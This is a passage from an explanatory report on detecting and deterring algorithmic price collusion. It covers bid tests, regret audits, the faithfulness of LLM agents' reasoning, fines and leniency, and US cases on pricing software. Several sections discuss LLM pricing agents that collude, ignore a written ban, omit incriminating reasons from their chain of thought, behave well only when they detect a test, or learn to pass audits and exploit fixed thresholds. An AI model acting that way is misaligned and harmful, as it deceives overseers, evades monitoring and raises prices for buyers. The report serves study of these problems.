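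Failing the test still doesn't prove collusion, because the test assumes that winning one auction doesn't affect a firm's later costs. A firm with little spare capacity might bid higher than the test allows, and one that expects to gain useful experience might bid lower.

An earlier draft, *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018), calls a test "safe" if competitive bidders always pass it. A safe test therefore avoids false alarms but may miss some cartels.

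Investigators can also examine who wins. Cartels often take turns or leave a contract to the firm that already holds it, but the same pattern could arise if the current holder has lower costs. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) focuses on auctions where the winning and losing bids were very close. Competing firms that bid almost the same amount should have similar costs. If the narrow winners are still much more likely than the narrow losers to be the current holders, cost differences are a less convincing explanation.

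A third method is to train a program on known cartels. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) does this with cases from Japan, Switzerland and Italy. It calculates statistics for every group of three firms that bid together in at least three tenders. The most predictive statistics were similar across the three countries. But pricing programs may collude in ways that the known cartels never did, and a program trained on those cartels could miss this collusion.

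### Auditing one seller's record

Online shops don't submit sealed bids, and a regulator may not have every competitor's data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs only one seller's records. A seller passes if its prices were close to the most profitable ones available, given what its rivals charged.

The audit measures calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret described in the section on Q-learning:

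R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit it would have earned in that round from a price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another price, making the same replacement every time that price occurs. Regret is the average gain from the best such rule. A seller counts as non-collusive if its regret shrinks towards zero as T grows.

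Suppose two sellers with no costs each charge 1, and 100 buyers split evenly between them. Each seller earns 50. If one had charged 0.99, it would have sold to all 100 buyers and earned 99, so its regret is 49 per round. The audit ignores any price war that the cut might have started. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation therefore has high regret, even if that is the best long-run plan.

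Replacing one price at a time lets the audit account for information that the auditor doesn't have. For example, a hotel in a business district can charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher. The audit compares the hotel's weekday price only with other prices the hotel could have charged on those days. If every hotel in the district raises its prices on the same days, the audit doesn't count this as collusion.

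A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned, so it can miss other ways the seller could have earned more. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Both charge 0.66, except that the first seller charges 0.30 to buyers it can recognise as valuing both products at 0.5 or less. The first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn from any single price, so it has no regret on the weaker measure. But it would have earned about 0.191 by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes this gain.

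### The data and the guarantee

For each round, the auditor needs the seller's price, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities with which its program chose among the possible prices. The auditor doesn't need the program's code, the demand formula or the rivals' records, but does need a plausible range for the seller's cost. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. This relies on the program's random experiments. If the program tries 0.99 in one round out of 100 and sells 100 units, the auditor counts 10,000 units for that round and none for the other 99, which gives the correct average of 100.
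2. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have added the most profit. Adding up these gains gives the estimated regret.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error, which is larger if the seller rarely experimented. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret that the regulator will tolerate.

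The original version requires the program to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. Almost any good program can meet this requirement by occasionally picking a price at random, at a small cost. But a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices altogether. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never tries, which is that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it does use, or to every buyer if it uses no lower price.

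If a seller in the example always charges 1, the auditor assumes it would have sold to all 100 buyers at 0.99, which is correct. However, the auditor makes the same assumption about a competitive seller that never varies its price, so that seller could fail the audit. Under the refined audit, sellers are responsible for producing enough data to clear themselves.

With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most r at its true cost is very likely to pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost is very likely to fail. In the refined version, these limits apply to regret under the worst-case assumption. A sufficient number of rounds is

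T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the smallest probability that the program gives to any price it uses. Regret here is per potential buyer. With 20 prices up to 1, a π of 0.01, a 5 percent chance of error and r = 0.1, the formula gives about 7.9 billion rounds. A seller that set a new price every second would need 250 years to produce that much data. The formula guarantees that this much data is enough, so less might do in practice. Even so, the researchers consider the audit better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

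### Whom the audit flags

The audit doesn't distinguish retaliation from poor learning. Two Q-learners that both charge 1.78 in the market of Calvano and colleagues have regret whether they have learned that a price cut starts a price war or have never tried a lower price. Hartline and colleagues regard the failure to optimise as a mistake that a regulator can reasonably ask firms to fix, since suitable algorithms exist. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also notes that algorithms can easily achieve low swap regret.

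When prices are high without threats, the audit can flag one seller and pass the other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the two sellers are a learner and an optimiser. The learner responds as well as it can to the optimiser's random prices, so it passes if its algorithm has no swap regret. The optimiser earns about 0.37 per round, but the learner charges almost 1, so the optimiser could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less. Its regret is therefore about 0.63, and it fails the audit.

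A regulator therefore has to audit every seller. The weaker measure would not be enough, since Hartline and colleagues (2025) construct a market in which both sellers satisfy it and still earn more than under competition.

The audit can also flag a seller that isn't colluding. In the last section's example of unequal speeds, the slow seller charged 1.64 and its faster rival 1.55. With the rival's price fixed at 1.55, the slow seller could have earned about 0.016 more by charging 1.51, so it would have some regret while the fast seller would have none.

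If the audit were applied to informants, it could pass the one that misled the evaluator. In the supplier example, when the corrector stays silent, the reporter earns more by misleading than by being honest, so it has no regret. The corrector gives up a reward by staying silent, so the audit would flag it instead. The evaluator could calculate this forgone reward only if some informant occasionally revealed the missing fact.

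An auditor who is unsure of a seller's costs may also mistake collusive prices for competitive ones. In the example with 100 buyers, charging 1 would look competitive only if the auditor thought that each unit might cost as much as 0.98. With less extreme prices, a much smaller error about costs is enough. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. The seller would pass if the auditor tolerated regret of up to 0.006 and considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

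That comparison seems to leave out the margin of error. The seller experimented in only 1 percent of its million rounds. By the paper's formula, the margin at 95 percent confidence would have been about 150, although no seller in that market could earn even 1 per round. With the margin included, the audit would have failed any seller with such a record, even a competitive one.

### Testing the agent itself

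An authority that can run the pricing program can test how it responds to situations that rarely occur in the market. Each test can rule out some explanations for high prices but not others.

| Test | Result | Explanation the auditor can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price | The rival doesn't respond | Retaliation deters cuts of this size |
| Force one seller to cut its price | The rival cuts its price | The rival ignores other sellers' prices |
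| Search for a better plan in a simulated market | The search finds one | The seller is already earning as much as it can against this rival |
| Match the agent with an unfamiliar rival | Prices fall | The agent can keep prices high with any partner |
| Match the agent with an unfamiliar rival | Prices stay high | High prices depend on habits learned with one partner |

When one seller is forced to cut its price, a price cut by its rival is weak evidence of punishment. In the original experiment, the rival's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.54. If the forced cut had been to 1.62, 1.54 would also have been the rival's most profitable price in a single round, so a competing seller might have charged the same. However, a competing seller would not have been charging 1.78 before the cut. An auditor should also force a price increase, because some Q-learners responded to a forced increase with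 a price war.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* showed with Q-learners that searching for a better plan is more informative. An auditor can't search exhaustively when the agent is a language model, so the auditor may miss a better plan. The model's answers also vary at random, so the auditor has to replay the same situation many times.

*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, by Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority, simulated a two-seller market with a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, with instructions in English and Portuguese. Prices settled above the competitive level even when the agents couldn't communicate, and the language of the instructions affected the results. An auditor would therefore need to test an agent with the firm's own instructions, in the language the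 firm uses.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that simulated tests can show that a pricing program does not collude. A real program may receive so many kinds of data that an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A firm could also design its program to behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Reading the code instead requires expensive experts, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave.

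The choice of unfamiliar rival matters too. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learners' collusion collapsed when they met sellers from other training runs, but this doesn't show that the original pairs were competing. A new rival that is a copy of the same language model may not be unfamiliar. In Tran and Yu's study, such copies kept prices high together even though they had trained against other partners.

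### Reading the agent's reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they choose a price. This gives an auditor evidence that a Q-table doesn't. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether the chain of thought matches what the models do. They used nine models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and six smaller open models. Copies of each model competed for 300 rounds in the market of Calvano and colleagues, in runs with two or three sellers. Gemma, one of the open models, took part only in the two-seller runs. One version of the instructions stressed long-run profit, and the other added that a lower price might attract a competitor's customers.

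Lee and Park measured two kinds of faithfulness. The structural measure compares the causes a model mentions with those that show up in the data. With two sellers, they had another language model read the reasoning and list claims such as "my competitor's price affects my profit". They then tested statistically whether past values of one variable helped predict another. A score of 1 means the two sets of links match completely. With three sellers, they compared the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped predict its own.

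The second measure, called intent faithfulness, compares how often a model's reasoning sounds competitive, cooperative or neutral with how often its prices fit each description. A price below the rival's last price counts as competitive, and one above it as cooperative. The divergence between the two sets of frequencies ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1.

| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers | Intent divergence, two sellers |
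|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Other open models | −2.20 to −0.30 | −1.57 to −0.55 | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

The most collusive models were not consistently the least faithful. GPT-5 had the highest structural score in both market structures, yet its profits were above the competitive level in both. Sonnet earned the most but had one of the lowest structural scores with two sellers. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between profit gain and structural faithfulness was −0.30, which is not statistically significant for so few models. With three sellers, the correlation across runs was 0.25, also not significant.

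The two-seller profit gains may be too high. Lee and Park's appendix gives a competitive profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, but the market's demand formula gives about 0.223 and 0.337. If the researchers calculated the gains from the appendix figures, the correct gains would be about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-5, 0.08 for Haiku and slightly negative for Mistral. The ranking would stay the same.

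Both measures of faithfulness also have weaknesses. When prices hardly change, the statistical test behind the structural measure may find no link between two sellers, even if each would respond to a price cut. In one three-seller run, Sonnet's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds, so its low structural scores could partly reflect stable prices. The intent measure compares only overall frequencies. A model would get a perfect score if it wrote cooperatively while undercutting its rival for 150 rounds, then competitively while charging more than its rival for the next 150. The measure also classifies two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price as neutral, not cooperative.

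Even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not detect collusion, because an agent can collude while describing its reasoning accurately. It might write that its rival charged 1.80 and would probably match any cut, so it will charge 1.80 again. All of this could be true, and an auditor looking for a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour would find none. The agent might never mention collusion, since it has made no agreement and is only trying to maximise its profit.

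Lee and Park conclude that an auditor cannot rely on written reasoning alone. Their results support this, but they didn't test how well an auditor could detect collusion by reading. They report that the open models never used cooperative language, and that the Claude models' stated intentions largely matched their prices. An auditor looking for cooperative language might therefore have identified some of the most collusive sellers, but would have missed Mistral's slightly raised prices.

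Other evidence suggests that reading what agents write would miss a good deal of collusion. Lee and Park cite work by Chen and co-authors (2025), in which models that used hints mentioned them less than 20 percent of the time. The agents that Fish and colleagues studied also seldom mentioned price wars in their plans, even in markets with high prices. Agents might also coordinate through messages that auditors cannot read, and their visible reasoning could then look entirely innocent.

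### Could an agent learn to pass?

A firm that knows how an authority tests for collusion can train its agent to pass. An agent that keeps learning while the authority penalises failures might also learn to pass without anyone intending it.

| Tool | Likely false alarms | Likely missed cases | Could a colluding agent learn to pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust bid tests | Few, unless winning affects later costs | Cartels whose bids look competitive | Yes, and human cartels appear to have done so |
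| Regret audit | Poor learners and sellers that rarely experiment | Sellers whose high prices fit a plausible higher cost | Only by imitating higher costs or hiding what it knows about demand |
| Forced price cuts | Competing sellers that respond to lower prices | High prices that don't depend on retaliation | Yes, if it recognises the test |
| Search for a better plan | Poor learners, if the auditor treats any missed profit as collusion | Collusion in which each seller is already doing its best | Yes, by learning to retaliate more effectively |
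| Unfamiliar rival | Agents that are merely slow to adapt | Collusion that works with only one partner | Yes, if it recognises the rival as unfamiliar |
| Written reasoning | Competing sellers that mention price wars | Collusion that the agent doesn't describe | Probably, by leaving out incriminating reasons |

The clearest evidence that colluders can learn to evade detection comes from human bidders. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms after an intervention and compared them with a control group. The firms changed how they bid and began to pass a test for bid-rigging, but the researchers conclude that they were still colluding and had learned to hide the evidence. A bidding program could do the same, for example by submitting losing bids close to the winning one.

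Having to pass a robust test may still limit what a cartel can do. Chassang and colleagues also report that cartels cannot use policies based on such tests to strengthen their collusion. With other screens, cartel members might enforce their agreement by threatening to expose anyone who breaks it to an investigation.

Testing an agent directly is least reliable when the agent can tell it is being tested. Lee and Park suggest asking a model how it would respond to hypothetical price changes, but warn that it might adapt its reasoning if it recognised the question as a test. An auditor could compare the model's answers with what it did when similar price changes happened in the real market.

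The regret audit has an advantage here because sellers that learn to pass it largely learn to compete. If the auditor knows each seller's cost and every seller passes, prices must be close to competitive, except where sellers ignore useful information about demand. If the auditor doesn't know their costs, sellers could all pass by pricing as if those costs were higher. To make this harder, Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could require third-party pricing programs to log the costs their users enter.

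## Can penalties and leniency deter agents that collude?

An authority that has evidence of collusion can fine the sellers. The fine can deter collusion even if colluding stays profitable, as long as it makes cheating on the other colluders the better choice.

### How large the fine has to be

In the two-seller example, each seller earns 50 per round at the monopoly price, or 100 once if it undercuts its rival and nothing afterwards. Suppose an authority now catches colluding sellers from time to time, and the fines cost each of them F per round on average. A seller that undercuts has stopped colluding and pays no fine. Colluding is at least as good as undercutting when

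(50 − F) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, or F ≤ 100δ − 50.

At a discount factor of 0.9, an expected fine above 40 per round deters collusion. With an expected fine of 45, each seller would earn 5 per round by colluding and nothing by competing. That stream of profit has a present value of 50, but undercutting brings in 100 immediately, so both sellers undercut. Collusion loses money only when the expected fine is above 50.

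More patient sellers can keep colluding under larger fines. The largest fine they can withstand is 10 at a discount factor of 0.6 and 49 at 0.99. Programs that reprice every few minutes have discount factors very close to 1, so a fine would deter them only if it took almost everything they gain from colluding. The limit also rises, from 40 to about 44, if the authority can still fine a seller for the round in which it cheats.

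The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the authority has a 1 percent chance of catching the sellers in any round, it must fine each of them more than 4,000, or 80 rounds of collusive profit, to deter them. The CMA notes that UK businesses face fines of up to 10 percent of their annual turnover. If a round lasts a week and the sellers have no other business, the fine is at most 260 each, and the authority would have to catch them in about 15 percent of weeks. The cap matters less for a firm that colludes on one product and sells many others.

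These figures assume that the sellers go back to colluding after each fine. If being caught ended the collusion for good, they would have more to lose, and with a 10 percent chance of detection per round, the limit would be 31 instead of 40.

Learning programs can respond to penalties too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Chica and co-authors in which Q-learners set prices for competing platforms. The researchers added a penalty to the learning update whenever a platform priced above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared at the highest penalties. In practice, the average would have to come from somewhere the colluders don't control, because two sellers charging the same high price are never above their own average.

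### Leniency for the first to report

Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that reports it. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Suppose the authority has a 5 percent chance per round of catching the two sellers without a report, and would fine each of them 400. Each seller's expected fine is 20 per round, which is too low to stop them from colluding. The authority then offers immunity to whichever seller reports first. The table shows a seller's expected fine in that round.

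| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays silent | 20 | 400 |
| Seller reports | 0 | 200 |

If both sellers report, each has an even chance of being first. A seller pays less by reporting, whatever its rival does, but both pay less if neither reports than if both do. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated play can protect a collusive agreement against reporting, just as it can against price cuts. A seller that undercuts its rival and reports the collusion in the same round earns 100 and pays no fine, but it gives up all future collusion. If it is certain that its rival will never report, staying silent is worth 300. If it instead thinks there is a 5 percent chance in each round that its rival will undercut and report, silence is worth only about 59 and reporting about 85. Leniency can therefore set off what Idowu and colleagues call a "race to confess"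 and break an agreement that would survive fines alone, but only if the colluders have some reason to distrust each other.

A reward for reporting makes the offer more tempting. In this example, a reward above 200 would break the agreement even if neither seller suspected the other. The authority would have to keep the reward below the rival's fine of 400, or the sellers could profit by taking turns to report each other. The CMA offers up to £250,000 to anyone who reports illegal cartel activity, including algorithmic collusion.

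### What leniency requires of AI agents

The dilemma exists only if the agents have different interests. If one company owns both, or a developer trains them on their combined reward, a report saves one agent 20 but adds 380 to the other's expected fine, so silence is better for both the owner and the agents. Agents with separate owners may also both choose silence if they are copies of one model and expect each other to reason alike.

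An agent also needs a way to report collusion. The Q-learners in the pricing experiments can only choose prices. A developer could add reporting as another action, but the program would have to try it many times to learn that reporting is profitable. It would also have little evidence to offer, since it made no agreement and its table contains only profit estimates. A language model's plans might be more useful as evidence. Idowu and colleagues suggest that agents hand over their logs, with larger penalty reductions for earlier reports. They also suggest adding whistleblower agents that earn rewards for exposing collusion. Such an agent would lose nothing when prices fell, although the colluders might still try to bribe it not to report them.

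The penalty has to affect whatever shapes the agent's behaviour. A language model that reads only prices and sales will never learn of a fine that its owner pays. Even if the agent accounts for the fine, delay weakens the effect. At a discount factor of 0.9, a fine that arrives 20 rounds later has a weight of only 0.12, so the expected fine would have to be about 330 to deter the agent as much as an immediate one of 40.

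A fine can still work through the owner, who can replace the agent or rewrite its instructions. The agent then doesn't have to understand the penalty, but the owner has to know what the agent is doing or expect to be fined even without knowing. Fining the owner also avoids a problem with penalties on the agent itself, such as excluding it from a market. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a banned agent slightly and release it under a new name.

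### A written ban against enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested whether sanctions work better than telling LLM agents not to collude. It used the Cournot market of Lin and co-authors, in which two firms choose how much to produce of two goods. Each firm can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes, but couldn't exchange messages.

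The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs with the same model and three with different models. Each pair played 15 times under each of three conditions:

- **No governance.** The prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor the agent's decisions. Breaking the ban had no consequences.
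- **Enforced rules.** The researchers published a "governance graph", a list of the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from good standing to a warning, then to fines and suspension, and could recover its standing by changing its behaviour. A program checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds and applied the rules. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. In every round, each agent read a notice about its status, its penalties and how to recover.

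To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how far one firm dominated each good (concentration) and how unevenly each firm divided its output between the goods (specialisation). They compared both with the competitive equilibrium and combined them into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| Measure | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
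| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The enforced rules lowered the average tier by 1.28, which is also about 1.28 standard deviations. With 90 runs in each condition, a drop this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). Runs with the same models aren't fully independent, so the researchers also treated each of the six pairs as a single observation. All six improved, which gives p = 0.03, the lowest value possible in this test with six pairs.

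The rules worked by punishing firms repeatedly rather than by deterring them from the start. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues aimed for an expected penalty at least as large as the whole gain from colluding. In the two-seller example, the expected penalty would be 50 instead of 40.

### Why the ban did little

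The written ban lowered the average tier in four of the six pairs and raised it in the other two. In the pair of GPT-5 Mini agents, the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The researchers conclude that a ban doesn't constrain agents that can profit from ignoring it.

Another possible reason is that the agents couldn't tell when they were breaking the ban. A competing firm also produces more of the good it makes cheaply, so an agent might not recognise that it was dividing the market. Under the enforced rules, a firm received notices that it was under review, with advice to diversify, which removed this doubt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice. Giving another group of agents the same notices without fines would help separate the two. In Garra's pricing experiment, a warning about monitoring seemed to lower prices under one of the two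 prompt wordings, so text alone may sometimes have an effect.

### What the tiers leave out

The tiers don't take prices or profits into account. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Lin's agents often settled on producing about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The demand formula reported for that experiment shows how this and some other outcomes would affect buyers.

| Each firm's output (cheaper good, other good) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
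|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium (47, 27) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Typical pattern among Lin's agents (80, 5) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| Complete division of the market (60, 0) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Equal output of both goods (30, 30) | 70.0 | 1,500 | 0 |

The typical pattern counts as severe collusion, but buyers pay less under it than under competition, and the firms earn no more. Two firms that each made 30 units of both goods would charge the monopoly price and still be in tier 0, which means no collusion. The enforcement program might have punished these two firms anyway, because it also looked for firms whose outputs stayed unusually similar.

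The fines may therefore have fallen partly on firms that weren't harming buyers. In one notice the researchers reproduce, a GPT-5 Mini firm lost its entire profit of $1,442 for a round. If the study used the same demand formula, that profit is almost exactly what the firm would have earned under competition.

Total profit fell by 16 percent under the enforced rules, but the fines may account for some of this, so the drop doesn't show how much buyers gained. The program also based its punishments on the same measures of concentration and specialisation that determined the tier, so agents that learned only to satisfy those measures would look as if they had stopped colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit the fixed thresholds, and that the experiment included only two firms, with no messages between them. The experiment shows that LLM agents change their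 behaviour when sanctions follow quickly and predictably, but whether such sanctions can lower prices remains untested.

### The legal gap

Laws against collusion target coordination between firms, not high prices themselves. UK and EU competition law prohibit agreements and "concerted practices", which are forms of coordination that fall short of an agreement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) that this requires some kind of agreement. Parallel behaviour isn't enough, because each firm might just be pursuing its own interests.

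Two firms whose Q-learners separately learned to keep prices high may never have agreed to anything, and might not know what their programs were doing. Their expected fine for collusion could then be zero, and they would have no offence to report in return for leniency.

In its March 2026 statement, the CMA says it may be able to use a market investigation to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. Such a remedy can change how a market works in future, but it doesn't impose the fines that deterrence depends on. The European Commission has also changed firms' behaviour without fining them. Idowu and colleagues describe how it made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they weren't bound to carry out, because the announcements could help them coordinate.

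### US cases on shared pricing software

The main US cases concern rivals that use the same software supplier. Fisher (2025) lists cases about housing, hotels and health insurance payments, all alleging a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy in which the supplier is the hub and its customers are the spokes. To prove this kind of price-fixing, plaintiffs must also show a "rim", an agreement among the customers.

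Two appeals courts have reached different results in cases about the same hotel software, made by Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026. In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels to proceed. The plaintiffs there say the software combined the hotels' private data on prices and occupancy, and that the hotels accepted its recommendations 90 percent of the time. They also say room rates rose while occupancy fell, even though casinos have a strong reason to fill their rooms with potential gamblers.

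Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) treats the claim about combined data as the most important difference between the cases. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* adds that the Las Vegas plaintiffs abandoned their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit didn't address it. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the two decisions don't conflict. The Third Circuit had to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, and it decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

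The largest payments so far come from the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that in October 2026 a judge approved settlements under which 41 property companies will pay $359.9 million in total. The companies deny wrongdoing. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the renters' case against it continues. *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reports that several states' claims also continue, although RealPage has settled with the US Department of Justice.

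None of this applies to agents that learn to collude by watching public prices. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, which summarises an analysis by Paul, Weiss, reports that courts have been more receptive to claims about combined confidential data than to claims about public information or a company's own data.

New state laws narrow the gap only slightly. California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. This could cover two shops that each give the same language model the other's public prices. But according to the wording quoted by Arnold & Porter (2025), the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy, so this ban still depends on some form of joint action. California also prohibits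 coercing others to adopt an algorithm's prices and, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms*, makes it easier for plaintiffs to bring a claim. New York's law applies only to rental landlords (Davis Polk, *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California*, 2025).

### Who could be liable

The most obvious candidate for a penalty is the firm that uses the agent. It chooses the instructions and the data, receives the profit, and can switch the agent off. Idowu and colleagues object that it is very difficult to trace collusion to a particular part of an agent's training, so penalties may be unfair to firms that didn't program the behaviour. A law could avoid the need to trace the cause by holding firms responsible for whatever their agents do. It would still need a reliable way to distinguish collusion from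 bad learning or high costs, or it would punish firms whose agents hadn't colluded.

Suppliers of pricing software already face claims. Cendyn is a defendant in the Atlantic City case, and California's law covers distributors as well as users. The CMA warns that pricing consultants could be liable if they use rivals' confidential information to make recommendations to those rivals, or help them exchange it.

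A company that sells a general-purpose language model to competing shops doesn't write their instructions, which strongly affected prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. But it may be the only party that knows the shops use the same model, and it can change how that model behaves. Making the company liable for collusion would give it a reason to test the model against copies of itself.

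A marketplace can see every seller's prices and could include penalties in its contracts with sellers. It could enforce them without proving that the sellers had agreed to collude, so it could act where competition law can't. But the marketplace may gain from high prices, so an authority might have to require it to act. The US cases described here target software suppliers and their customers rather than marketplaces.

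### Testing agents before use

A regulator could avoid having to prove an agreement by requiring firms to have their agents tested and certified before use. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, call for simulations with differently worded prompts and for firms to disclose the prompts they use. In their small test, two Gemini agents chose how much to produce of two goods. When the prompt was about efficiency, the agents divided the market completely within two rounds. When it was about dominating the competition, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. Each test lasted ten rounds, but the results suggest that an innocent-looking prompt can lead agents to divide a market.

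The CMA also suggests that businesses stress-test their prompts and consider adding explicit instructions not to collude. Testing could catch problems before they raise prices for buyers. The instructions seem less promising because the written ban achieved little.

The main objection to certification is that an agent's behaviour depends on its rivals. Four models with two prompt wordings give eight kinds of seller and 330 possible four-seller markets. Running each market 20 times, as Lee did for 11 combinations, would take 6,600 simulations. After certification, the firm might change its prompt, the supplier might update the model, or the agent might keep learning. An agent that recognised the test could also behave differently during it.

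Certification could even weaken deterrence if it protected firms from later penalties. Jain and Kiran want regulators to create "safe harbors" for agents that decide independently. If passing a test were enough to qualify, a firm would have little reason to check what its agent did afterwards. A regulator could instead base the protection on the agent's record in the real market, using something like the regret audit.
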